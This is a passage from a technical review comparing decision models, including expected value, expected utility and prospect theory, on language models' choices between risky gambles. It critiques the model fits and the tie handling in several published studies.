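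The researchers pooled each language model's 2,700 choices and fitted five value models to them, all with a logit rule. Four use the amounts of money: expected value, expected utility with a power function, and two versions of prospect theory without probability weighting, one with a single exponent and one with separate exponents for gains and losses. In separate prompts, each language model also rated how it would feel about winning or losing each amount, from −50 to 50. The fifth value model replaces the money with a curve fitted to these ratings. *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016) had found that a model of this kind predicted people's choices better than models based on monetary value.

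The table gives the BIC of each value model when each prompt contained one choice. The lowest BIC in each row is in bold.

| Language model | Expected value | Expected utility | Prospect theory, one exponent | Prospect theory, two exponents | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,521 | 2,158 | 2,147 | **2,041** | 3,288 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,560 | 1,250 | 1,134 | **1,095** | 3,261 |
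| GPT-4o mini | 3,527 | 3,370 | 2,709 | **2,681** | 2,782 |
| GPT-5 nano | 879 | 886 | 872 | **736** | 2,161 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,382 | 1,119 | 1,044 | **1,028** | 1,856 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1,890 | 1,335 | **1,273** | 1,280 | 2,898 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,055 | 1,352 | **1,292** | 1,298 | 2,486 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,234 | 3,028 | 3,013 | **2,832** | 2,945 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3,751 | 3,555 | 3,560 | 3,424 | **2,708** |

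A version of prospect theory had the lowest BIC for eight of the nine language models, at least 143 points below expected value in each case. But a curved utility function alone often produced most of the improvement in fit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, expected utility achieved between 65% and 91% of the reduction in misfit that prospect theory with two exponents achieved over expected value.

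Loss aversion was weak. When Marks and Vollberg fitted the mixed choices, the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick, and the other seven estimates were between 1.03 and 1.19. Tversky and Kahneman's median for people was 2.25, so prospect theory's lead did not come from loss aversion as strong as people's.

Part of the lead may arise because curvature compensates for the logit rule, which can predict too many errors at small stakes. The amounts in this study varied by a factor of 60, and the researchers did not try another error rule. In the mixed choices, a shared exponent can do little beyond this compensation when λ is near 1, because it hardly ever changes which option has the higher value.

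The money-based models don't capture Llama 4 Maverick's general tendency to refuse gambles. It took the gamble in only 32% of choices where the gamble had the higher expected value, and in 23% where it had the lower one. The published pseudo-R² figures imply that a single-parameter model, which predicts the same probability of gambling in every choice, would have a BIC of about 3,020. This is roughly 400 points better than the best money-based model, even though the single-parameter model ignores the amounts. For GPT-4o mini, the same kind of model would fit better than expected value but not better than prospect theory.

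The money-based models did badly on Llama 4 Maverick because none of them has a term for a general reluctance to gamble. The feelings model is more flexible, since it puts separate weights on the gamble's gain, the gamble's loss and the sure option. Marks and Vollberg do not treat the feelings model's better penalised fit as evidence that feelings affected the choices, because Llama 4 Maverick did not have access to its ratings when it chose.

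### All the gambles in one prompt

GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also chose under two other conditions. In one, a single prompt listed 45 choices and the language model returned a list of answers. Expected value had the lowest BIC in only one of the study's 19 data sets, GPT-5 nano's answers in this condition.

| Value model | Parameters | Misfit | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 258.3 | 523.8 |
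| Expected utility | 2 | 257.1 | 528.7 |
| Feelings | 3 | 254.8 | 531.2 |
| Prospect theory, one exponent | 3 | 255.4 | 532.5 |
| Prospect theory, two exponents | 4 | 255.0 | 538.8 |

Prospect theory's three extra parameters reduced the misfit by only 3.3, which lowered BIC by 6.6 points, while the penalties for those parameters raised it by 21.6. This is good evidence that prospect theory adds little here, but whether expected value ranks first depends on the size of the penalty. AIC penalises each parameter less and would put all five models within three points of each other, with expected value last. Even on BIC, expected value's lead of 7.4 over the feelings model has a 95% interval from −14.0 to 26.3.

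Ties, where the gamble's expected value equals the sure amount, explain much of the difference from the condition with one choice per prompt, where prospect theory led by 143 points. In both conditions, GPT-5 nano took the gamble in at least 99% of choices where the gamble had the higher expected value and in 0.2% where it had the lower one. But it gambled on 14% of ties with one choice per prompt and on 44% with all the choices in one prompt. The expected-value model always predicts 50% for ties, so a rate of 44% barely worsens its fit.

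Not every language model follows expected value when the choices are listed together. Kimi K2.5 then took only 82% of the gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure amount, and prospect theory led by 312 points on penalised fit.

In the other condition, each prompt included the language model's own earlier ratings and choices. The feelings model fitted Kimi K2.5's choices much better than prospect theory did, with a BIC of 985 against 1,393. But the feelings model had an advantage because it used each simulated participant's own ratings, while prospect theory used one set of parameters for all 30. When Marks and Vollberg fitted prospect theory to each participant separately, its BIC fell to 819, even with penalties for 90 parameters. The simulated participants may simply have differed in how they treated money, perhaps because each built on its own earlier answers.

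### Stock trades and the cost of ties

The second study by Marks and Vollberg presented the gambles as stock trades. A news announcement would raise a stock's price by one percentage or lower it by another, with equal probability, and the language model could buy the stock or leave it. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 each faced 1,350 of these choices under all three conditions.

Three of the six data sets contain exactly the same choices: GPT-5 nano with one choice per prompt, GPT-5 nano with all choices in one prompt, and Kimi K2.5 with all choices in one prompt. In all three, the model bought every stock with a positive expected return and declined every stock with a negative one. It also declined all 184 ties, in which the possible rise equalled the possible fall.

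| Value model | Parameters | Misfit | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 127.7 | 262.7 |
| Expected utility | 2 | 127.7 | 269.8 |
| Prospect theory, one exponent | 3 | 11.0 | 43.6 |
| Prospect theory, two exponents | 4 | 7.2 | 43.2 |

Prospect theory's penalised fit is about 219 points better than that of expected value, even though the language model never chose an option with a lower expected value. The gap comes from the 184 choices between options with equal expected value. Each of these adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the misfit of expected value, for a total of 127.5, while the other 1,166 choices together add only about 0.2.

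A simpler repair would be to add a constant to the logit rule:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − β × [EV(gamble) − EV(sure option)]))

A positive c makes gambling less likely whatever the amounts. Marks and Vollberg did not fit this model. The figures in the next paragraph were calculated from their published results, after the pattern of choices was known.

The smallest positive expected return on offer was 0.05 percentage points. A c too small to outweigh that return still rules out ties, so with a large enough β the model predicts all 1,350 choices correctly. If β has no upper limit, the misfit can be arbitrarily close to zero, which leaves a BIC of about 14, the penalty for two parameters. The researchers limited β to 100 in their fits. With that limit, the misfit would be roughly 8 and the BIC roughly 31, judging by how often their procedure for drawing gambles produces such small returns.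 Both BICs are better than prospect theory's 43.2.

In prospect theory, λ has the same effect as the constant. With a linear value function, any λ above 1 and below 1.11 predicts every choice correctly, because whenever the possible rise exceeded the possible fall, it did so by at least a ninth. The fitted λ was 1.106, just inside this range. This value reflects the study's list of percentages as much as anything about the language model, and Marks and Vollberg mark it as uninterpretable.

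Adding a gamble such as a stock that could rise by 10.2% or fall by 10% would separate the two explanations. A chooser with a λ of 1.106 would decline it, while one that only avoids ties would buy it.

### Ties in the money gambles

In the first study, about 572 of each language model's 2,700 choices were ties. These ties add 396 to the expected-value model's misfit, whatever the language model chose. For GPT-5 nano, they account for 91% of that model's total misfit.

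The published tables allow one more model to be scored exactly. It uses a single fitted probability of gambling for all ties and expected value with a logit rule for all other choices, so it has two parameters. This calculation was also made after the fact. The table's three middle columns give the share of choices in which the language model took the gamble.

| Language model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Tie | BIC, best prospect theory version | BIC, expected value with a tie rate |
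|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% | 2,041 | 2,449 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% | 1,095 | 1,436 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 2,681 | 3,524 |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 736 | 558 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% | 1,028 | 1,273 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% | 1,273 | 1,866 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% | 1,292 | 2,030 |
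| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% | 2,832 | 3,061 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 3,424 | 3,357 |

With the tie rate, the result for GPT-5 nano reverses, and the two-parameter model leads prospect theory by 178 points. The two-parameter model also moves slightly ahead for Llama 4 Maverick, though neither theory describes Maverick's choices well. Prospect theory still leads by about 230 to 840 points for the other seven language models.

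A single rate for gain-only, mixed and loss-only ties may understate the role of ties. A language model that took the sure option in every gain-only and mixed tie but gambled in every loss-only tie would gamble on roughly 40% of all ties, given how the researchers drew the amounts. Both expected utility and prospect theory can reproduce this familiar pattern of caution with gains and risk-taking with losses. Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 gambled on 38% of ties, which is close to that figure. But a language model that gambled on 38% of each kind of tie would have the same overall rate, and the published tables do not separate the three kinds.

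Better predictions for ties could reduce expected value's misfit by at most 396. Prospect theory's improvement over expected value is smaller than 396 for every language model where it won the comparison, except GPT-4o mini. So for most of these models, the published figures are consistent with ties explaining anything from a small part of prospect theory's lead to nearly all of it.

Some of the other choices clearly depart from expected value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about one in six gambles that were worth more than the sure option, and GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of those that were worth less. Breaking ties in favour of the sure option cannot explain either pattern. A curved utility function, or errors when the two options were close in value, could explain some of these choices.

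Other studies have also found that language models settle ties by avoiding risk. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 three options in mathematical notation, all with the same expected value. When the models could say they were indifferent, they almost always did. When they had to choose, they took the certain option in all 399 valid answers. In one answer, o3 worked out that the expected values were equal and called the certain option "a natural tie-breaker".

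Newer systems seem to do the same. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, in steps of one. The full-size GPT-5.6 switched to the sure option at an estimated 9.49 tokens, which the researchers describe as perfect risk neutrality. They don't discuss ties, but the estimate would fall about halfway between 9 and 10 if the model gambled when offered 9 sure tokens and took the sure option when offered 10, where the expected values are equal.

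The older GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.1 at 9.29, so OpenAI's models have moved closer to expected value. If a language model departs from expected value only when there is a tie, its choices at ties determine which value model has the lower BIC. Claude Opus 5 gave up some expected value to avoid risk even without a tie, switching at 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself and at 7.98 when it chose for a person.

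### A tendency to gamble whatever the amounts

The other BIC comparison did include a constant tendency towards or away from gambling, but only as an addition to prospect theory. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices, again divided equally into mixed, gain-only and loss-only. The researchers compared the models with 747 people who had done a similar task in an earlier study.

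The language models started with 500 points and were instructed to maximise their total. This instruction, which Marks and Vollberg did not give, should favour expected value. The language models also saw the outcome of each choice and rated their happiness after every two or three choices.

Wang, Liu and colleagues fitted four models to each session. The first two were expected value and prospect theory with one exponent and no probability weighting. The third added a constant to prospect theory's logit rule, as in the formula above. The fourth instead added two parameters that limit how often the chooser gambles, one for gain-only choices and one for loss-only choices. If L is the probability from the logit rule and b is the parameter, the probability of gambling is:

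b + (1 − b) × L, if b is positive

(1 + b) × L, if b is negative

A chooser with a b of 0.2 gambles at least 20% of the time, however bad the gamble, and one with a b of −0.2 gambles at most 80% of the time, however good the gamble. Psychologists call these tendencies approach and avoidance. *Age-dependent Pavlovian biases influence motor decision-making*, a study of people, used such parameters because prospect theory could not explain why people gambled less for rewards of any size as they got older.

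The table shows how far each model's BIC was above that of the best model.

| Value model | Parameters | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 1,032 | 2,083 | 2,290 | 1,856 | 18,529 |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 566 | 1,891 | 1,729 | 1,157 | 12,822 |
| Prospect theory with a constant | 4 | 299 | 293 | 174 | 402 | 3,733 |
| Prospect theory with approach and avoidance | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

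The overall totals come mostly from the human data, but the ranking is the same for each of the four language models on its own. The approach and avoidance model scored best despite a penalty 540 points larger than that for expected value. The researchers fitted each session separately, so each extra parameter added about 135 points to the penalty over 30 sessions.

Ties can't explain why expected value did so badly here. One choice in ten was a tie, or 270 for each language model. Predicting every tie perfectly would lower the BIC of expected value by at most 374 points, but it was more than 1,000 points behind in every case.

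For two of the language models, the constant improved the fit much more than the parameters that define prospect theory. Adding curvature and loss aversion to expected value lowered GPT-4's BIC by 192 points, and then adding the constant lowered it by another 1,598. For GPT-4o, the reductions were 561 and 1,555. The two reductions were about equal for GPT-4.1, at 699 and 755. Curvature and loss aversion lowered BIC more than the constant only for GPT-3.5, by 466 points compared with 267.

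These figures depend on the order in which the parameters are added. Curvature and loss aversion might improve the fit a lot, or hardly at all, if the model already had the constant. Testing this would require a model with expected value and a constant, which was not among the four.

The success of the approach and avoidance model could also be partly due to errors on easy choices. The plain logit rule predicts that a chooser almost never refuses an excellent gamble, while a ceiling of 80% allows for refusals one time in five. A lapse rate would also allow for these refusals, so without a comparison that includes one, it is hard to say how much of the improvement reflects a real tendency to approach gains or avoid losses.

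The missing constant may also have affected the estimates of loss aversion. The average λ fell from 2.72 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4.1, which would mean that GPT-4.1 gave losses little more than half the weight of equal gains. But the approach and avoidance parameters do not apply to mixed choices, where the alternative was always zero points, so the fitted model can only account for a general willingness to gamble in those choices by lowering λ. The researchers also did not allow λ to fall below 0.5. Given the average of 0.57, at least half of GPT-4.1's sessions had estimates below 0.64, close to that limit.

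Expected value with a constant is easy to fit, and Marks and Vollberg have published every choice from their main experiments. Fitting it to those choices would show how much curvature and loss aversion add for each of their nine language models once the constant accounts for a general reluctance to gamble.

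## Comparisons by prediction of unseen choices

Both BIC comparisons in the previous section used only 50:50 gambles and scored each value model on the same choices used to fit it. A stronger test would vary the probabilities and score predictions of choices left out of the fit. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test comparing expected value with full cumulative prospect theory on a language model's own choices.

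Three studies come close to comparing prospect theory with simpler models on unseen choices. Their figures suggest that expected value predicts nearly all of reasoning models' choices, so prospect theory could improve the predictions only slightly. Conversational models depart from expected value more often, but the published tests can't show whether prospect theory would predict their choices between new gambles.

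### Three pairs of gambles, stated or shown as histories

Ge and colleagues, whose study appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States. Everyone chose within the same three pairs, in gain and loss versions:

- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

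Some prompts stated the payoffs and probabilities. Others showed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, drawn at random, and the chooser had to work out the odds from them.

The researchers' main version of prospect theory has one exponent, one weighting parameter γ, and separate inverse temperatures for gains and losses. They chose parameter values that minimised the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between predicted and actual choice frequencies. Predicting 50% for a chooser that always takes the same option gives an error of 0.25. They also reported the correlation between predicted and actual frequencies, which shows whether the two rise and fall together. Each cell below gives the correlation, then the error.

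| Chooser | Prospect theory, stated odds | Prospect theory, histories | Regret theory, stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1.00, 0.001 | 0.98, 0.010 | 0.61, 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.98, 0.007 | 0.98, 0.009 | 0.53, 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.96, 0.014 | 0.94, 0.025 | 0.45, 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (conversational) | 0.87, 0.015 | 0.58, 0.047 | 0.77, 0.03 |
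| DeepSeek-Chat (conversational) | 0.77, 0.040 | 0.45, 0.048 | 0.48, 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 0.71, 0.053 | 0.55, 0.078 | 0.58, 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 0.55, 0.050 | 0.58, 0.106 | −0.26, 0.10 |
| People | 0.79, 0.004 | 0.53, 0.022 | −0.24, 0.01 |

Prospect theory fits the reasoning models almost perfectly and the conversational ones less well. The smaller open models show the same split when the prompt states the odds. The correlation was 1.00 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and 0.64 for the conversational version. When the prompt gave histories of outcomes instead of odds, the mathematics model's correlation fell to 0.54, so training for reasoning doesn't always make a language model predictable.

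Error and correlation can give different impressions of how well a theory predicts choices. For people, the predictions had very low error but only a moderate correlation with the actual choices, because the shares choosing each option stayed fairly close to one half. Even regret theory, whose predictions went in the wrong direction, had an error of only 0.01 for people.

The near-perfect fit for reasoning models isn't evidence for prospect theory over expected value. A rule with no parameters, which always takes the higher expected value, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the three frontier reasoning models across all the prompts. Its correlation was below 0.5 for the frontier conversational models and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues think the correlation for people was so low because the gambles selected for the study were ones on which people tend to depart from expected value.

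They also fitted expected value with a logit rule, but their appendix reports only the inverse temperature β and not how well the rule fitted. With stated odds, β reached its upper limit of 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. It was between 14 and 95 for three of the conversational models. For GPT-4.1 and people, it fell to its lower limit of 0.01, where expected value predicts that both options in every pair are equally likely to be chosen. Prospect theory must therefore capture something about the choices of GPT-4.1 and people that expected value misses, although it could be peculiar to these three pairs.

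### How new the test choices were

Ge and colleagues write that they scored the fitted models on a held-out set, but they don't say how they chose it. This matters a great deal because the gambles they state make up only six questions, three about gains and three about losses. Each question appears in two option orders and with three kinds of requested explanation, which makes 36 prompts. But prospect theory has no term for order or explanation, so it makes the same prediction for all six versions of a question.

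Four parameters therefore have to produce only six different predictions. The predictions for losses aren't independent of those for gains, because both use the same exponent and γ. If the researchers divided the prompts at random, the test set repeated gambles from the fitting data. If they held out one whole pair, they had only two pairs left for estimating four parameters. Under either arrangement, a good score would be weak evidence of how well prospect theory predicts choices involving a new gamble.

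The missing terms also lower the score for any conversational model that changes its answer with the order of the options.

### GPT-5.1's choices under three sets of parameters

For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the main table gives an exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, which would mean that the model is risk-averse and gives small probabilities too much weight. Both estimates fall outside the 95% intervals in the appendix, which are 1.28 to 1.35 for the exponent and 1.14 to 1.22 for γ. The alternative version of the theory, which replaces the second inverse temperature with a loss-aversion parameter, gives 1.33 and 1.16 for the same choices, which would instead mean that the model is risk-seeking and gives small probabilities too little weight. The error is 0.001 for the main fit and 0.002 for the alternative.

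The contradiction is possible because both sets of parameters favour the same options. In a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500, for example, dividing the payoffs by 5,000 makes the gamble worth w(0.80) and the sure option worth 0.70 raised to the power of the exponent.

- With 0.87 and 0.81, the gamble is worth 0.737 and the sure option 0.733.
- With 1.33 and 1.16, the gamble is worth 0.824 and the sure option 0.622.
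- With 1 and 1, which is expected value, the gamble is worth 0.80 and the sure option 0.70.

The next table shows the same calculation for all three gain pairs. Each figure is the value of the first option divided by the value of the second, so a figure above 1 means the first option has the higher value.

| Exponent and γ | 33% of 100 or 34% of 96 | 80% of 5,000 or sure 3,500 | 10% of 7 or 20% of 4 |
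|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 and 0.81 | 1.013 | 1.005 | 0.964 |
| 1.33 and 1.16 | 1.019 | 1.325 | 0.918 |
| 1 and 1 (expected value) | 1.011 | 1.143 | 0.875 |

All three rows favour the first option in the first two pairs and the second option in the last. All three also reverse every preference in the loss versions. Without probability weighting, every exponent between about 0.73 and 1.24 favours these same options.

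This also gives a rough idea of the fit that the appendix leaves out. Suppose a language model always takes the option with the higher expected value, and the payoffs in each pair are divided by the largest one in that pair. (Dividing all payoffs by 5,000 would make the predictions for the first and third pairs close to 50%, which is inconsistent with the tiny errors that Ge and colleagues report.) With a β of 1,000, expected value then predicts the first option 97% of the time in the first pair, almost always in the second and almost never in the third. Its mean squared error is about 0.0002, compared with about 0.0003 for prospect theory with 0.87 and 0.81, so prospect theory's three extra parameters don't improve the fit here.

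The estimates for people were 0.87 and 0.79, nearly the same as GPT-5.1's, and Ge and colleagues took such similarities to suggest similar risk preferences. But lowering γ from 0.81 to 0.79 reduces the value of the gamble on 5,000 from 0.737 to 0.727, just below the sure option's 0.733, which reverses the predicted choice. Around these parameter values, the options in each pair are almost equally valuable, so changing a parameter's second decimal place can reverse a predicted choice. That may be why very different choosers had such similar estimates.

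The histories are more informative because each is a separate random sample, so the odds vary from prompt to prompt. With the histories, GPT-5.1's estimates were 1.01 and 0.99, and both intervals included 1. DeepSeek-R1's were 0.99 and 1.00, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.98 and 0.99. With this wider range of odds, the main version of prospect theory was almost identical to expected value for all three models. The alternative version differed from expected value a little more, with estimates of 1.04 and 0.94 for GPT-5.1 and 0.84 and 1.24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

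### Why regret theory did so badly

Regret theory's error of 0.15 for GPT-5.1 is suspiciously high. The usual form of the theory covers every combination of the two options' payoffs and contains expected value as a special case, so with well-chosen parameters it should fit GPT-5.1 about as closely as expected value does.

The way Ge and colleagues matched the payoffs may explain this. Their formula compares "corresponding outcome pairs". If this means comparing the two winning payoffs and weighting the difference by each option's own probability, the third pair comes down to 7 against 4. The formula then favors the 7 whatever the parameters, although the 4 is twice as likely and has the higher expected value. Under this reading, the published parameters give an error of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.64 for a chooser that always follows expected value, compared with the reported 0.15 and 0.61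 for GPT-5.1.

So the result probably counts against this way of matching payoffs, not against regret theory in general. The cause of the failure is harder to identify for GPT-4.1 and people, whose choices follow expected value less closely.

### Utility functions tested on new gambles

In their 2025 study of risk profiles, Wang and colleagues tested how well several families of utility function predicted language models' choices between new gambles. They generated two sets of 10,000 questions and asked six small open models, from 2024 and early 2025, to choose between two gambles with two payoffs each. The chance of the larger payoff varied from 20% to 80%, and the expected values ranged from $100 to $1,000. The two gambles had different expected values in one set and equal expected values in the other. The researchers fitted each family with a logit rule and counted how often it predicted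 the language model's choice on a separate test set.

The table shows the results for gambles with different expected values. CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion. Epstein-Zin utility comes from the economics of saving and can separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. Saha's expo-power function lets risk aversion rise or fall with the stakes.

| Language model | Best family | Its accuracy | Power utility | Prospect theory value function |
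|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Epstein-Zin | 69.6% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Epstein-Zin | 93.9% | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRRA | 74.9% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CRRA | 82.7% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Epstein-Zin | 73.7% | no fit | no fit |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Saha | 60.1% | no fit | no fit |

Prospect theory's value function never comes first, but this is very weak evidence against the theory. Every payoff was a gain and the reference point was zero, so the loss-aversion parameter λ had no effect and the value function was the same as power utility. The appendix mentions starting assumptions for two probability-weighting functions, but the tables contain no results for them. The researchers also list linear utility, which is expected value, among their models but don't report its accuracy.

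The gap between CRRA and prospect theory can't be a real difference between the theories either. CRRA utility is:

u(x) = (x^(1 − r) − 1) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, this is power utility with an exponent of 1 − r, except that one constant is subtracted from every value and the result is divided by another. Neither constant changes which gamble is better. The estimate of r for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.564, so a power function with an exponent of 0.436 would predict the same choices and also score 82.7%. Prospect theory's 71.7% therefore reflects the parameter values that the fitting procedure produced.

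Epstein-Zin utility had the largest lead, 38 points over the next family, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But when there is only one gamble and no saving, it ranks gambles in the same order as CRRA, apart from the effect of small constants that keep the computation stable. Its fitted risk aversion was 3.53, so CRRA with r = 3.53 should have done just as well, but the fitted CRRA model scored 55.8%.

The scale of the utilities may explain this. With an r of 3.53 and payoffs in the hundreds, CRRA utilities differ by only a few millionths, so the logit rule gives each option a probability of about one half unless β is very large, and the researchers' starting assumption favoured a β of a few units. Epstein-Zin utility didn't have this problem because it stays on the scale of money. A power function with a positive exponent can't represent this much risk aversion, so prospect theory's value function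 would have lost some accuracy here even with a perfect fitting procedure.

A chooser with a risk aversion of 3.53 values a 50:50 gamble between 100 and 900 at only about 131, because the gamble's value depends almost entirely on the lower payoff. A rule that chooses the option with the higher minimum payoff, the first step of the priority heuristic, might therefore have predicted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices nearly as well, but Wang and colleagues did not include such a rule.

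Accuracy also has to be compared with a base rate. If a language model takes the less risky gamble 70% of the time, a rule that always predicts the less risky gamble is 70% accurate. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each language model took the riskier gamble or the first option, so readers can't tell how much of the 60% to 94% accuracy comes from the utility functions.

Some scores well below 50% suggest that simple rules could have beaten or nearly matched the best model families. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Epstein-Zin utility predicted 31.2% of choices correctly. Reversing its predictions would have scored 68.8%, compared with 60.1% for the best family. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices between gambles with equal expected values, reversing the worst family's predictions would have scored 79.9%, compared with 83.0% for the best family.

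The two Qwen rows need particular caution because one may be partly a copy of the other. The base model and the instruction-tuned model have identical scores, to the second decimal, for six of the seven families. Two different systems answering thousands of random questions would hardly ever match so closely.

Later in the study, Wang and colleagues did use a version of prospect theory in which loss aversion matters. They set the reference point at 500 dollars, so smaller payoffs counted as losses, and generated choices with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 exponents and λ. They then trained the six language models on these choices with direct preference optimisation, which rewards a model for preferring one answer to another. After training, the models agreed with choices generated in the same way on 85% to 93% of new gambles. How well prospect theory predicts a language model's choices can therefore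 depend on the model's training.

### Language models predicting people

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of varied gambles, with 9,831 choice problems that at least 15 people each had answered. The researchers asked language models either to predict what a person would choose or to choose as if they were a participant. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, all from 2024.

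When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the larger models followed expected value closely. In the version where the models chose for themselves, the correlation between their choices and the higher expected value was 0.93 for GPT-4o and 0.91 for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 0.48 for people. The researchers collected one answer per problem in this condition, so the mean squared error is the share of problems on which a model did not choose the option with the higher expected value. The error was 0.037 for GPT-4o and 0.045 for GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4o chose that option about 96% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo about 95.5%. Llama-3-70B did so about 92% of the time and Llama-3-8B 75%.

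Expected value achieved this with no fitted parameters, on gambles with many different probabilities. Any other value model could predict at most about an additional 4% of GPT-4o's choices.

However, the prompt may have helped, because it described the task as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to follow expected value. But it also said that a negative reward would bring a bonus of zero. Someone who took that literally would ignore the size of any loss and sometimes depart from the expected value of the stated payoffs.

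Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlations with expected value fell to 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-4 Turbo. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 behavioural models to GPT-4 Turbo's answers in this condition. These were its predictions of other people's choices and not choices of its own, but the comparison includes several of the rivals in one table:

| Value model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
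| Priority heuristic | 0.18994 |
| Expected value | 0.16134 |
| Regret theory, linear utility | 0.15918 |
| Regret theory, curved utility | 0.12278 |
| Expected utility | 0.11435 |
| Prospect theory | 0.11427 |
| Mixture of Theories | 0.09835 |

Expected utility achieves 99.8% of prospect theory's improvement over expected value. The fitted probability weighting function was close to a straight line, so it added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues don't mention a held-out set for this table, but with thousands of problems and so few parameters, overfitting is unlikely to have changed the results much.

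The best model, Mixture of Theories, combines two utility functions and two weighting functions. When researchers fit it to people's choices, one weighting function is usually straight and the other S-shaped. For GPT-4 Turbo, one was straight and the other nearly flat, as if the language model usually used the stated probabilities but sometimes treated all outcomes as equally likely. Mixture of Theories still had a root-mean-square error of about 31 percentage points, so it left much of GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour unexplained.

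GPT-4o's reasoned predictions of people's choices were more rational than the choices people actually made. In one check, researchers told it that the chooser was a monkey, and its predictions correlated with real human choices at 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompt gave the chooser's age and sex.

Language models predict people's choices better when they have examples to learn from. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) gave language models a sample of people's certainty equivalents for two-outcome gambles and asked them to predict others. The predictions were about as complete as those of two-parameter cumulative prospect theory. Prospect theory was more restrictive than the language models because it could have fitted fewer other patterns.

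### Newer systems and larger stakes

Nobody seems to have repeated Liu and colleagues' test with the systems of 2026, but a November 2026 experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues is consistent with its results. Nine language models chose between a gamble on 20 tokens and a sure amount. When choosing for themselves, seven switched when the sure amount was between 9.50 and 9.64 tokens, as a chooser who follows expected value would. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and the older Llama 4 Maverick switched at 10.44. Asking earlier OpenAI models to reason before answering brought their choices closer to expected value, as Liu and colleagues also found.

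A harder test is to fit a model in one setting and use it to predict choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this with three social dilemmas, games in which a player's interests conflict with the group's. Models fitted to a language model's choices in one game had some predictive value in the others. Preferences estimated from standard choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games.

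Mikaelson and colleagues also tested the simplest change of setting for gambles, a change of stakes. They offered a 50:50 gamble that paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and raised that expected value in steps from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the percentage by which the sure amount was below the expected value when the models switched to it.

| Language model | Expected value of 10 dollars | Expected value of 10 million dollars |
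|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of expected value at every level. For the other four models, expected value predicted the small gambles better than the large ones.

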